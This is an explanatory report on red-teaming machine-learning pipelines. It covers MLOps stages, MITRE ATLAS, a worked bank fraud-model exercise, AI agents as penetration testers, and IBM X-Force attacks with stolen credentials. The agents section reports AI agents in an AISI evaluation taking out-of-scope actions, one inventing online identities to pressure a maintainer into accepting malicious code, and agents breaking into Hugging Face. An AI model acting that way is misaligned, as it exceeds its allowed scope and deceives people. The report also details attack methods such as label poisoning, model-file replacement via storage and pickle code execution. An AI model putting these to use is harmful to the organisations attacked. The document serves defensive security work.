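# Red-teaming the machine-learning pipeline, from training platforms and model evaluation to hosted AI services

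## The machine-learning pipeline and what it means to attack it as a test

Red-teaming a machine-learning pipeline means attacking, with the owner's permission, the people, data and software that produce a model and deliver it to users. The model is only one of the targets. An intruder who wants to get malicious mail past a company's spam filter could reword the mail until the filter misjudges it, alter the examples used to train the filter, replace the file that holds the trained filter, or log in as the engineer who approves new versions. A security team that tests only the wording of mail will miss most of what a real intruder could try.

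MLOps, short for machine learning operations, is the set of practices and software used to collect data and then train, test, deploy and monitor models in a repeatable way. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, dates the term to 2015. The idea came from DevOps, which joins software development and operations so that a company can release small changes often. An MLOps platform, such as Azure Machine Learning, Amazon SageMaker, Vertex AI or MLflow, runs the stages in one place.

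MLSecOps is security work at each of those stages. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, argues for it in its August 2025 guide, *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*. Early DevOps teams left security to a check at the end of a release and suffered for it, and the foundation thinks machine learning has now reached the same point.

Many companies own none of the machines involved and instead use AI-as-a-service, in which customers run, train or query models on a provider's computers. The customer and the provider share responsibility for security, and OpenSSF advises customers to make the provider's controls a regular part of their own risk assessment.

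### One model, from raw data to monitoring

OpenSSF divides the life of a machine-learning system, such as the company's spam filter, into nine stages. NVIDIA's AI red team uses eight, from the first requirements meetings to shutting the system down. The boundaries between stages differ slightly, but the assets are much the same.

Before any data arrives, a solution architect and a cloud administrator create accounts, set permissions, and decide where to store data, code and secret keys. An attacker wants the keys and the ability to change permissions. OpenSSF assigns to this planning stage all ten threats in the machine-learning top ten from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, because a careless decision here can make any of them possible later. For example, if nobody plans a limit on how many queries one user may send to the filter, the omission does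 no harm until the filter goes live.

Data collection comes next. A data engineer runs the software that gathers messages and their labels ("spam" or "not spam"), and the people who attach the labels also have access. An attacker might want to steal the messages, which are private, or change the labels. Outsiders without an account can also affect this stage, since anyone who emails a customer may contribute a training example.

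A data scientist then experiments, usually in notebooks, which are documents that mix runnable code with its results. An experiment tracker records each attempt. When a design looks promising, the data scientist submits a training job to a cluster of machines, where it runs under its own account. The running job brings the data, the code, its credentials and the expensive processors together in one environment.

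During evaluation, a test engineer checks whether the new filter is good enough by running it on messages that were not in its training data. The engineer uses an evaluation harness, the software that gives a model its test tasks and records the scores. An attacker at this stage would target the test set or the recorded score. An attacker with write access to the test data could get a bad filter through every check.

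A filter that passes testing goes into the artifact store and the model registry, which are easy to overlook because neither OpenSSF nor NVIDIA counts them as a stage. The artifact store holds the file of trained weights, the numbers that determine how the filter behaves. The model registry records which version the company has approved for use. MLOps engineers and the automated build system can write to both. OpenSSF describes an intruder with write access to the store who swaps a tested model for another one, after which deployment proceeds as usual because nothing checks the file's integrity. The fix is to sign the file cryptographically after testing and verify the signature before loading it. OpenSSF warns that signing provides no protection if nobody verifies the signatures.

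The company deploys the filter behind an endpoint, a network address that accepts a message and returns a verdict. MLOps and infrastructure engineers administer the endpoint, and every customer can query it. A user who collects enough verdicts may be able to build a working copy of the filter or recover pieces of the mail the company trained it on.

Finally, the team monitors accuracy and watches for drift, the slow change in real mail that makes an old filter worse. The logs contain users' messages, so they are also worth stealing. An attacker may also want to defeat the monitoring, for instance by setting off so many false alarms that staff stop looking. In many companies, the new mail then goes into the training set and an automated process retrains the filter, so anyone who can influence the mail arriving in production can influence the next version.

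OpenSSF's table of who works at which stage can help a tester guess which accounts have the broadest access. The product security engineer appears at all nine stages, and the MLOps engineer at six, from planning through to monitoring. The table lists duties rather than permissions, but permissions tend to follow duties, so an MLOps engineer's stolen account probably gives more access than a data scientist's.

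### Why a pipeline differs from ordinary software

Much of a machine-learning pipeline is ordinary software, with web servers, cloud storage and passwords, and ordinary security work applies to it. Machine-learning systems also have weaknesses of their own, but NVIDIA points out that they would need that work even without those weaknesses.

Training data shapes a model's behaviour. A programmer can read the rules of a conventional mail filter line by line, but a trained filter's rules exist only as weights learned from its data. One of OpenSSF's scenarios shows why this makes review difficult. A configuration file tells the pipeline to draw equally on two sources of data, and an insider with write access changes the mix to 70/30 in favour of the less carefully cleaned source. The model gets worse, but the usual checks find nothing wrong because both sources have already passed validation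 and the checks ignore the proportions. Requiring a second person to approve changes to such files would close this gap.

AI systems are also harder to test than conventional programs. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) contrasts the predictable failures of rule-based programs with those of AI systems, which can behave differently when a tester repeats the same query. Models can also memorise parts of their training data and later output them, a kind of leak with no close equivalent in conventional programs.

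A model file saved in pickle, a Python format common in machine learning, can run code when a program loads it. Opening a weights file may therefore be closer to running a stranger's program, though staff tend to think of the file as data. NVIDIA suggests blocking pickle files outside development and converting production models to a format less prone to the problem, such as ONNX. Its red team would prefer that nobody used pickle but considers the restriction a workable compromise.

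Training jobs have broad permissions. A job has to read a large store of data, install software libraries, use costly processors and write out a finished model, and the simplest way to allow this is to give its account generous access. Patel and colleagues report that notebooks and experiment trackers also often have broad permissions, and they cite research by IBM X-Force on what an attacker with valid credentials can do on commercial platforms. NVIDIA recommends separating privileges between phases so that a break-in at one phase does not automatically spread to the rest. Without that separation it usually will spread, because each phase depends on the output of the one before.

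Data scientists and AI engineers handle the sensitive data. OpenSSF, citing a 2024 survey on security education, concludes that they know much less about security, on average, than conventional software developers do.

### Four kinds of security test

The term "red-teaming" has become loose in AI. Harguess and Ward relate it to other security tests using an "inverted pyramid" from Vest and Tubberville's 2019 book on running red teams. The vulnerability assessment is the wide layer at the top, the penetration test is in the middle, and the red-team exercise is the point at the bottom. Tests lower in the pyramid are deeper and closer to what a real attacker would do.

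A vulnerability assessment looks for known weaknesses without exploiting them. The assessors first list every component, including datasets, model versions and software libraries, in an AI bill of materials. They compare the list with published threats, scan for faults, and check controls such as data encryption and limits on who may retrain the model. For the spam filter, they might report an outdated library and an endpoint with no limit on queries, but they could not tell the company how much damage the two might do together.

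In a penetration test, the testers attack chosen components within an agreed scope, usually on a replica to avoid damaging the live system. Here they would exploit the missing query limit by sending the filter many messages, to find out whether its answers are enough to build a copy. The result is often a matter of degree. Harguess and Ward describe an attack that cuts a model's accuracy in detecting objects from 90% to 40%, which plainly matters. A fall of 10% might or might not matter, depending on what the model is for.

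A red-team exercise starts from an attacker's goal, such as stealing the weights or getting one particular message delivered. The team may use any technique a real attacker might, within legal and ethical limits. It often works without warning the defenders, because the company also wants to learn whether they notice. Some exercises begin from an assumed breach, where the company gives the team some access, such as one employee's credentials, and the team spends its time on what happens afterwards.

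Model red-teaming is adversarial testing of a model's outputs and actions, done either as part of a red-team exercise or on its own. The pyramid has no layer for it. Harguess and Ward classify it as penetration testing. In their example, researchers asked a language model for help with making drugs and laundering money, and got partial answers to some reworded requests. AI developers commonly call this "red-teaming", as Harguess and Ward acknowledge in their introduction. So when a company says it has red-teamed its model, readers can't tell whether anyone tried to steal the weights file.

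The pyramid seems poorly suited to this distinction because it sorts tests by depth, while model red-teaming differs from the other kinds in its target. NVIDIA instead sorts by the kind of weakness. Its assessments cover reconnaissance, technical vulnerabilities, model vulnerabilities, and harm and abuse. NVIDIA prefers to keep security specialists and data scientists on the same team or on adjacent ones, rather than give each area to a different team, and reports that they learn more and work more effectively that way.

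### How much the attacker knows

Any such test also has to settle what the attacker knows at the outset. Patel and colleagues describe three levels.

A black-box attacker has only public access. Against the spam filter, they can send messages, observe the verdicts and how long they take, and read whatever the company has published about its methods. A grey-box attacker has partial inside knowledge, perhaps from a leaked document or one stolen password, and can learn which software the company runs and what family of model it uses. A white-box attacker can read the weights, the training data and the settings. Insiders may already have this access, and outsiders can gain it through a stolen administrator's account. The weights let an attacker calculate which small change to a message will flip the verdict, whereas a black-box attacker has to find one by trial and error.

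Patel and colleagues treat the levels as steps that an intruder climbs during an attack. In practice, an attacker can be at more than one level at once. MITRE ATLAS (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that organisations often take an open-source model design and train it further on their own data. An outsider who reads about the design on the company's blog can build a similar model and practise attacks on it, with white-box knowledge of the copy but only black-box access to the company's model. The levels can also differ between parts of the pipeline. For example, an attacker may have a complete copy of the weights but not know how the company's network is laid out.

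### Three groups of stages

Nine stages are too many for most people to keep in mind when mapping attacks, so Patel and colleagues sort them into three groups, according to where the valuable components and entry points are concentrated.

| Group | Main assets | Typical ways in |
|---|---|---|
| Design and Setup | Accounts and permissions, secret keys, code repositories, artifact registries | Privileged accounts, weak separation between projects, tampering with shared software images |
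| Model Development and Evaluation | Data pipelines, labelling tools, notebooks, training clusters, model registries | Bad data at the point of collection, notebooks with broad permissions, altered registry entries |
| Operations | Endpoints, logs and monitoring, live data stores, automated release systems | Malicious queries, weak authentication, altered files that pass for routine updates |

The same groups apply to large language models, with a few additions such as stored prompt templates and the connectors a model uses to access outside tools. Decisions in Design and Setup matter most because they determine which attacks are possible in the other two groups.

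Patel and colleagues call the groups non-overlapping, but that seems too strict. They put artifact registries in Design and Setup and model registries in Model Development and Evaluation, though one person with one password may well control both. They also acknowledge that attack paths cross the boundaries between groups. The grouping is more useful for sorting findings than for describing how the pipeline is laid out.

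### How MITRE ATLAS is organised

Patel and colleagues use the ATLAS catalogue to place individual attacks within their groups. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled ATLAS on its older ATT&CK, which security teams use to describe intrusions into ordinary computer networks. The columns of ATLAS are tactics, the aims an attacker has along the way, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. Each tactic has techniques, the methods for achieving it, and some techniques have sub-techniques. Separate entries cover mitigations and case studies.

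MITRE ATLAS release 2026.07 has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers every level of access to a model, from using a product that contains one to holding its weights. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model or poisoning the real one.

Lateral Movement, the use of one compromised machine or account to reach others, joined the list only in October 2025, although it is a basic part of network intrusions. The entry names model registries, experiment trackers, notebooks and training pipelines as likely destinations, the same components the spam filter passed through.

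Each technique also has a maturity label, which MITRE introduced in September 2025. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines the labels by the level of evidence behind a technique's use. "Feasible" means that researchers have made the technique work in a research or academic setting, while "Demonstrated" and "Realized" indicate stronger evidence. A tester with limited time can use the labels to decide what to try first. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the website now has a filter for this.

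MITRE now releases the catalogue monthly, so any total needs a release number. For release 2026.05, *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the training company CyberDefenders, gives about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. The case studies include authorised exercises as well as criminal intrusions, so the guide's description of them as real attacks on real systems is true only in a broad sense. Its opening example is an attack by Microsoft's red team on one of Microsoft's internal models.

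## How an end-to-end exercise is planned, run and scored

In 2020, according to MITRE ATLAS, Microsoft's AI red team set out to disrupt a service inside the company's Azure cloud platform. The team gathered information about the target model, then entered the network with a valid account. It found the model file and the training data and copied both out by ordinary means. Working offline with the copies, it crafted inputs that the model would misjudge. It then reached the production model through an exposed API (an interface that lets programs send requests to a service), confirmed that the inputs worked there too, and replayed them to achieve its goal. ATLAS lists eight steps, with a sentence on each, and does not record whether Microsoft's defenders noticed any of them.

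Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* (2021) reports a conference talk by Hyrum Anderson of Microsoft about what looks like the same exercise, though neither account mentions the other. The target was a web portal for requesting computing resources, along with the model that decides which physical machine will host each request. Anderson's team started with a working login, assuming a real attacker could get one by phishing or from a reused password. The team found that anyone could read the training data and key parts of the data-collection stage, and used these to build a rough copy of the model. They practised on the copy because they did not know what logging surrounded the real one. They found requests that would make the model put too much work on one machine, then submitted them from a different account, which could deprive everything else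 running on that machine of resources.

If the two accounts describe one exercise, they differ on what the attack relied on, which affects the fix. In the ATLAS account, the team took the model file, so tighter permissions on that file would have hindered them. In Anderson's account, the training data was enough, so restricting access to the file would have changed little. Anderson recommended a check that stops the model from overcommitting a machine, whatever the request, which should help in both cases.

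### The goal, the inventory and the likely attacker

Microsoft's team knew what would count as success before it started. Harguess and Ward make setting the objective the first phase of an exercise because the later phases refer back to it. The red team then analyses the target, obtains the model or builds a substitute, develops the attack, launches it and measures the impact. The system's owner has a good deal to settle before the red team begins.

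A bank might use a model that scores every payment for fraud and blocks the suspicious ones. Each Sunday night, an automated job retrains the model on recent payments and the labels ("fraud" or "legitimate") that the bank's investigators attach to them. A usable goal for the exercise is to make the retrained model approve a payment of a kind that the current model blocks, within four weeks and before anyone intervenes. "Test the security of the fraud model" would be a poor goal because nobody could say when the testers had reached it.

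The bank next inventories its models, data and dependencies. For each item, it should record who can write to it and what reads from it, because the attack will travel along those connections. The inventory should include the investigators' case-handling system because every label comes from it, though few people on the machine-learning team would think of it as part of the model.

The threat model describes who might attack, what they want and what they could plausibly get hold of. For the bank, a fraud ring with one stolen login is a more natural choice than a foreign intelligence service trying to steal the model's weights. NVIDIA sorts the possible damage into technical, reputational and compliance risk, and notes that one event can cause all three. For example, a technical flaw can lead to a breach that embarrasses the company and brings a fine.

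NVIDIA also suggests tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident without touching any system. In one of its scenarios, someone has left a storage area containing production models open to the public, and an outsider has changed the files. Staff have to work out who is responsible for the models and whether that person would know about the change. If they can't, the bank has probably found its first problem in an afternoon, and should fix it before paying a red team to demonstrate it.

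The OWASP GenAI Red Teaming Guide (January 2025) covers generative AI and divides the work into the model, the safeguards built around it, the infrastructure, and behaviour in live use. NVIDIA's categories are based on the type of weakness and suit any machine-learning system, so they fit the bank's model, which produces a score rather than text. If the bank added a customer chatbot, the OWASP guide would be more useful. NVIDIA says its method organises work but does not prescribe a process, so the bank would still have to write the plan.

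The last planning decision is what access the testers start with. Microsoft's *Red teaming using cutting edge threat simulation* described an "Assume Breach" strategy for the company's cloud in 2014, and the bank can do the same by giving the testers one data scientist's login. MLOKit, an IBM X-Force tool for attacking machine-learning platforms, also starts from stolen credentials. This saves the bank weeks of phishing by the testers, but it learns nothing about how hard it is for an outsider to get that first login.

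### Permission and rules of engagement

The rules of engagement are the written agreement on what the testers may do. The bank's rules would list the systems in scope, the permitted techniques, the customer data that testers may look at or keep, the few employees who know about the exercise in advance, and a person who can stop it at any hour. Harguess and Ward want stakeholders to agree on the boundaries beforehand so that a test does not corrupt a production model or expose users' data.

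A company can give permission only for what it controls. If the bank rents its machines from a cloud provider, it can authorise attacks on its own accounts, storage settings and notebooks, but not on the provider's management systems or another customer's data. The large cloud providers publish penetration-testing policies that list what customers may do without asking, and these generally rule out overloading a service. A customer who wanted to repeat Microsoft's Azure exercise would need the provider's specific consent, because the attack harms whoever else is using the same machine. The bank may also need consent from any outside company that supplies a model or a labelling service.

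Independent researchers have no contract. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it does not protect researchers under another country's law.

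Some companies fill part of the gap with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow stated rules. The exact wording matters for AI testing, because a promise about software flaws might not cover someone who gets a model to produce forbidden text. Researchers who are safe from a lawsuit may still lose their accounts if an automated abuse filter flags their tests. A company also cannot make promises on behalf of its cloud provider.

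### Testing a model without spoiling it

Weekly retraining is another reason for the bank's testers to work on a replica. If a tester changes a label in the live data on Saturday, the change may by Monday have affected the weights used to assess customers' payments. That is harder to undo than breaking a web page, which the tester can fix by restoring the old version.

One drawback of a replica is that the bank's defenders may not be watching it. One compromise is to split the exercise. The testers use the live network up to the point where they could alter the labels, then stop and leave a harmless marker file to prove that they could write to the storage. The marker is a small text file with an agreed name and a random code. It has to sit outside any folder the training job reads, or the job may take it in as data or crash on it. The testers carry out the rest of the attack on a replica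 that uses synthetic customers, moves no money, and sends its logs to the bank's real monitoring system so that the defenders still have a chance to notice.

If the rules permit changes to live data, the bank must be able to undo them. Before the exercise, it takes a snapshot of the labels and records a cryptographic hash of every dataset and model, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. Afterwards, it restores the snapshot and compares the hashes. Restoring the labels does not repair a model trained on altered ones, so the bank has to discard that model and anything built from it, then train again from clean data.

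The testers should tag their own payments from the first day so that the weekly training job can leave them out. These payments are easy to forget, but a live system logs them like any others, and without tags the next Sunday's job would train on them as if customers had made them.

### The bank's five-step path

The path below starts from the data scientist's login and ends with the forbidden payment.

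| Step | Access it needs | Control that fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enter the notebook service | The data scientist's password | The service accepts a password alone | Require a second proof of identity |
| 2. Find the training job's key in a shared notebook | A data scientist's normal rights | Staff keep a long-lived key in plain text | Issue short-lived keys from a protected store |
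| 3. Change some labels from "fraud" to "legitimate" | The training job's key | The job can write to labels it only needs to read | Make its access read-only |
| 4. Let the Sunday job train and approve a new model | Nothing further | The test set comes from the same altered labels | Keep a separate test set under another team's control |
| 5. Send the payment | An ordinary customer's account | No other check backs up the model | Add fixed limits and human review for large payments |

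Only steps 3 and 4 are specific to machine learning. Any one of the first three repairs would block this path, but an attacker who found the label store read-only could still try the case-handling system.

To score the path for detection, suppose that the bank's defenders have a 0.3 chance of detecting each of the five steps, independently of the others. They miss all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so they have about an 83% chance of detecting the intruder at some point. But they miss the first three steps with probability 0.7³, or about 34%, and by then the altered labels are in place. In roughly half of those cases the defenders never notice anything, and in the other half they first notice during retraining or at the payment.

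The independence assumption is doubtful, and the error could be large. Suppose that every system on the path sends its logs to one collector, and that half of all banks like this one have misconfigured it. Defenders detect each step with probability 0.6 where the collector works and detect nothing where it doesn't. The average for a single step is still 0.3, but defenders now miss the whole path with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4⁵, which is about 51%, three times the earlier figure. Attackers will also prefer steps that they expect nobody to watch, so a detection rate averaged over all possible steps probably overstates how often defenders would detect a real attack.

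If the model is retrained weekly and the attacker has to alter labels before three successive Sundays to shift it far enough, steps 3 and 4 each happen three times, and the defenders get nine chances to detect the attack instead of five. Under the simple model, the path then goes undetected only 4% of the time (0.7⁹). That figure is hard to believe because a rule that missed the first batch of altered labels will very likely miss the second.

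### Evidence, report and retest

Training is partly random, so a payment approved after a single retraining run is weak evidence that the altered labels caused it. The testers should retrain the replica several times with the original labels and several times with the altered ones. If the payment gets through in nine of ten runs with the altered labels and in none with the original labels, the altered labels are almost certainly the cause. Nine in ten is then the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve a defined forbidden result.

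For each step, the testers also record whether it worked, whether it left a log entry, whether the entry raised an alert, and whether anyone acted on the alert. Suppose the bank's testers reach their goal, four of the five steps leave log entries, and one entry raises an alert, which an analyst closes as routine data-science work. The bank had the information it needed in its logs but did not act on it, and fixing that problem requires different changes from fixing a lack of logging.

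The bank should not turn that result into a detection rate. With one alert in five steps, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%, and that calculation also assumes the steps are independent. A single exercise is more useful for finding what to repair than for estimating probabilities, so the 0.3 in the example would have to come from many exercises.

The report that Harguess and Ward describe covers the whole chain of events, including missed chances to detect it, along with the risks and recommended repairs. A debrief usually follows. They want the findings to reach both the developers, who can change the design, and the defenders, who can improve detection. The developers should also keep the defenders informed about how the system works and what has changed. At the bank, someone who knew what the training job normally does might have hesitated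 to close the alert.

After the repairs, the testers replay the path from the same login, then try a close variation, such as changing labels through the case-handling system. A repair to permissions should hold until someone changes the permissions, but a repair that relies on the model, such as training it to recognise the forbidden payment, needs to be tested again after every few retrainings because each Sunday's retraining could undo it.

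### AI agents as testers

Work like this takes skilled people a long time, so there is interest in giving some of it to AI agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 70 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the tester must attack an AI system to retrieve a hidden string. The agents could run code and query the target but not see inside it, and most had ten attempts at each challenge. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 at least once and succeeded in 46.9% of its attempts. That model is now several generations old, so the scores are out of date. The benchmark's choice of tasks is a more lasting limitation. Twenty of the challenges concerned prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, while only one concerned poisoned data and one concerned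 copying a model through its answers. A high score would therefore be weak evidence of an agent's chances on the bank's path.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on longer attacks in cyber ranges, or simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also solved a second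 range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to solve.

The agents started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts. In the bank's terms, AISI measured whether an agent could reach the last step, so the results can't provide any of the 0.7s in the detection calculation.

AISI has since built a harder range. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger controls and no planted route through it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for a GPT-6.2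 Astra run, far less than a team of human testers would cost.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real intrusion. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A fault in the range's router also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to shield, so they in effect began from an assumed breach. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff to respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

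Separate tests give that caution some support. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security company's evaluation from September, the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evasion, compared with 51% on evasion for its predecessor. Current agents therefore look strong at finding a way through a network and much less reliable at staying hidden, though one company's challenges are thin evidence that they are weak at hiding. An agent is probably already worth its cost to a bank that wants to know which paths exist, but it may be a poor substitute for a careful human intruder when testing whether the defenders would notice one.

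Agents also need stricter rules of engagement than people do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation in which agents took 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had not specifically told them not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible by permitted means. In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

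AISI paused its riskiest evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI could resume most of its work after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and revising how it designs the tests. The bank's equivalent would be to run the agent only in the replica, with no network route to the live payment system and with someone watching who can shut it down.

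## Attacks on machine-learning platforms with stolen credentials

The bank's testers started from a data scientist's login because it gives access to much of what an attacker might want. On an MLOps platform, one login may open the notebooks, training machines, stored data, artifact store and model registry. An attacker who steals it doesn't need to find a flaw in the platform's software, because each request looks like the data scientist's own work.

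IBM X-Force Red, a team that simulates attacks for IBM's clients, has published two studies of what an attacker can do with a stolen login. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* (Hawkins and Thompson, January 2025) describes attacks on Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. *Becoming the trainer* (Hawkins, later in 2025) covers Amazon SageMaker, MLflow and, again, Azure, and describes seven scenarios that Hawkins and his colleagues had performed for clients.

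In both studies, the attacker starts with a stolen credential. Such credentials usually come from shared folders, internal wikis, employees' workstations, phishing, or passwords left in public code.

### From a stolen login to stolen data and models

The Azure attack in the first study uses device code phishing. Microsoft lets people sign in on a device without a keyboard by typing a short code on another machine. An attacker starts such a sign-in, then persuades a data scientist to enter the code on Microsoft's real website. The attacker receives an access token, a temporary credential used in place of a password, and can download any model the data scientist can access. Multi-factor authentication may not help, because the victim completes that step too.

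The attack on BigML is even simpler. The attacker finds an API key in a public code repository and uses it to download the company's private datasets. BigML's keys have no expiry date, so a key that someone published by accident years ago may still work.

The Vertex AI route is longer and looks more like an ordinary network intrusion, because only the last step involves machine learning. An employee opens a phishing attachment, and the attacker gains wider rights through Active Directory, the system that manages accounts on many company networks. The attacker uses those rights to get into a machine-learning engineer's workstation, where Google's command-line software has stored access tokens. With a token, the attacker can export every model the engineer can access.

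Hawkins and Thompson call model theft "model extraction", though that term more often means reconstructing a model from its answers to queries. Theft is simpler and gives the thief an exact copy. The thief can sell the copy, use it instead of paying to train a model, or practise attacks on it offline, as Microsoft's team did in 2020. Hawkins adds that model files sometimes contain passwords for other systems.

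X-Force Red released its MLOKit tool along with the first study. The tool sends requests to a platform's normal programming interface, so it relies on the stolen account's permissions and exploits no bug. The June 2025 version supports five platforms and has nine modules, according to the slides for Hawkins's conference talk *Becoming the Trainer* (2025). The modules check whether a credential works, list what it can reach (projects, datasets, models and notebooks), download datasets and models, replace a model's files, and attach a start-up script to a notebook. A skilled tester could do all of this by hand, so the tool mainly saves time. It also lets defenders who don't know a platform well generate realistic attack traffic to check their alerts.

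### The seven client scenarios

In the table, S3 is Amazon's file storage service, where SageMaker keeps its models. The first two scenarios form one path, so they share a row. The three middle AWS rows list the minimum permissions that Hawkins states. He gives no minimum for the other paths, so their entries are inferred from what the attacker does.

| Scenario | Starting credential | Permission needed | Systems crossed | Result |
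|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Data scientist's Azure login, taken from a workstation | Opening a notebook that contains an MLflow password | Workstation, Azure notebook, MLflow server | Theft of a registered model |
| 3 | Access token for a code repository, found in a shared folder | Changing training code | Repository, SageMaker training machine | Control of the machine and any secrets on it |
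| 4 | AWS key in a public GitHub account | Full access to SageMaker | SageMaker notebook | Administrator control of the notebook's machine |
| 5 | AWS key in a public GitLab account | Read-only access to SageMaker and S3 | Registry, S3 | Theft of a registered model |
| 6 | AWS key | Read-only access to SageMaker, full access to S3 | Registry, S3, endpoint | Replacement of the model and control of the endpoint |
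| 7 | Azure token from phishing a data scientist | Reading models and writing to their storage | Registry, storage, endpoint | Replacement of the model and control of the endpoint |

The MLflow path depends on people saving passwords in notebooks, which is easy to do and lets anyone who can open the notebook read them. The data scientist used Azure for notebooks and a separate MLflow server for tracking experiments, so strong sign-in rules on Azure would not have protected MLflow once an intruder was reading the notebook. The fix is to have the notebook fetch the password from a secret store each time it runs. An intruder who can run code as the data scientist may still be able to fetch it, but reading old notebooks is no longer enough, and the store records each request.

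In scenario 3 the attacker used a stolen token to enter the company's code repositories, without ever holding an Amazon credential, and looked for the files that define what MLflow runs in a training job. Hawkins notes that training environments commonly fetch and run updated code automatically, or that staff fetch it on a schedule. Either way, the code the attacker altered ran on a SageMaker machine and gave the attacker control of it. Such machines frequently hold credentials for MLflow or a company's main data stores in environment variables, which are settings that any program on the machine can read. Requiring a second person to approve changes to training code would have blocked this path, as would limiting the token to read-only access.

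In Scenario 4, the attacker abuses a SageMaker feature that lets customers attach a script to a notebook, usually to install software. The script runs whenever the notebook starts. The attacker stops a notebook, attaches a script and restarts the notebook, and the script runs with full administrator rights on the notebook's machine. This attack requires administrative access to SageMaker, so it's less alarming than some of the others, and a data scientist might notice the restart.

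The read-only permission in scenario 5 deserves more concern than it usually gets, because anyone who can read a trained model's file can copy the model. Companies tend to grant read-only access freely because a reader can't break anything.

These scenarios are good evidence that the paths exist in real companies. We can infer little from them about how common the paths are, because Hawkins does not report the number of clients, the failed attempts, or how often a client's defenders noticed. IBM also sells this kind of exercise and has no reason to publish uneventful ones.

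### How storage access gets around the registry's approval

The most important finding on permissions comes from Scenario 6, in which an attacker who had no permission to change anything in SageMaker, including the registry, still replaced a registered model.

This works because the registry doesn't hold the model. Hawkins's slides show this arrangement on three platforms. A registry entry points to a training job (or an experiment run, in MLflow), and the files that the job produced sit in separate storage with its own permissions. Suppose the bank's reviewer approves version 7 of the fraud model. The registry records the approval and the training job that produced version 7, whose output is in a storage folder. An attacker with read-only access to the registry uses the entry to find the folder, then downloads the files, alters them and uploads them under the same names. The registry still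 shows version 7 as approved by the same reviewer on the same date, but the next deployment loads the altered files.

So the reviewer has in effect approved a location whose contents can change afterwards. Tightening the registry's own permissions would make no difference to this attack.

Hawkins replaced a pickle file with one containing his own code, which ran when the file was loaded and gave him control of the machine behind the endpoint. From there an attacker can read customers' queries and the model's answers, or look for credentials to other systems. Hawkins replaced the whole model, which a company would probably notice because the endpoint would stop giving sensible answers, but he points out that an attacker could add the code to the working model instead. He advises testers to try this outside production.

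The attack probably requires fewer permissions than the minimum Hawkins states. He gives that minimum as Amazon's ready-made permission sets, and the one for full S3 access covers every storage area in the account, including deletion. But his detection query for this attack looks for only five recorded actions: listing the models, reading one model's description, checking whether the storage keeps old versions, downloading a file and uploading a file. Of these, only the upload changes anything, so a custom role that let a data scientist overwrite files in one model folder would very likely be enough. A company that responds to the finding by replacing full S3 access with a narrower role may therefore still be vulnerable.

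A running endpoint also generally keeps its copy of the model in memory, so the new file doesn't take effect until the next deployment or restart. That delay gives defenders some time, though it would be a week at most at a bank that retrains every Sunday.

### Identities that the platform creates

The IBM paths use permissions that somebody at the company granted. Cloud platforms also create their own accounts to do work for customers, which Google calls service agents. A training job on Vertex AI runs as a service agent. Google grants the agent's permissions automatically, and the customer may never have looked at them.

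When a program runs under an account with broad permissions, someone without those permissions can sometimes get the program to act for them. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this on Vertex AI in November 2024. In *ModeLeak*, the attacker starts with one permission, to create custom training jobs. A custom job runs whatever code its creator supplies. The researchers' job ran as a service agent that could read, write and delete in all of the project's storage and read all the tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. They used their code to take control of the job, retrieved the agent's credentials from the machine, and used those credentials to access data that their own account could not.

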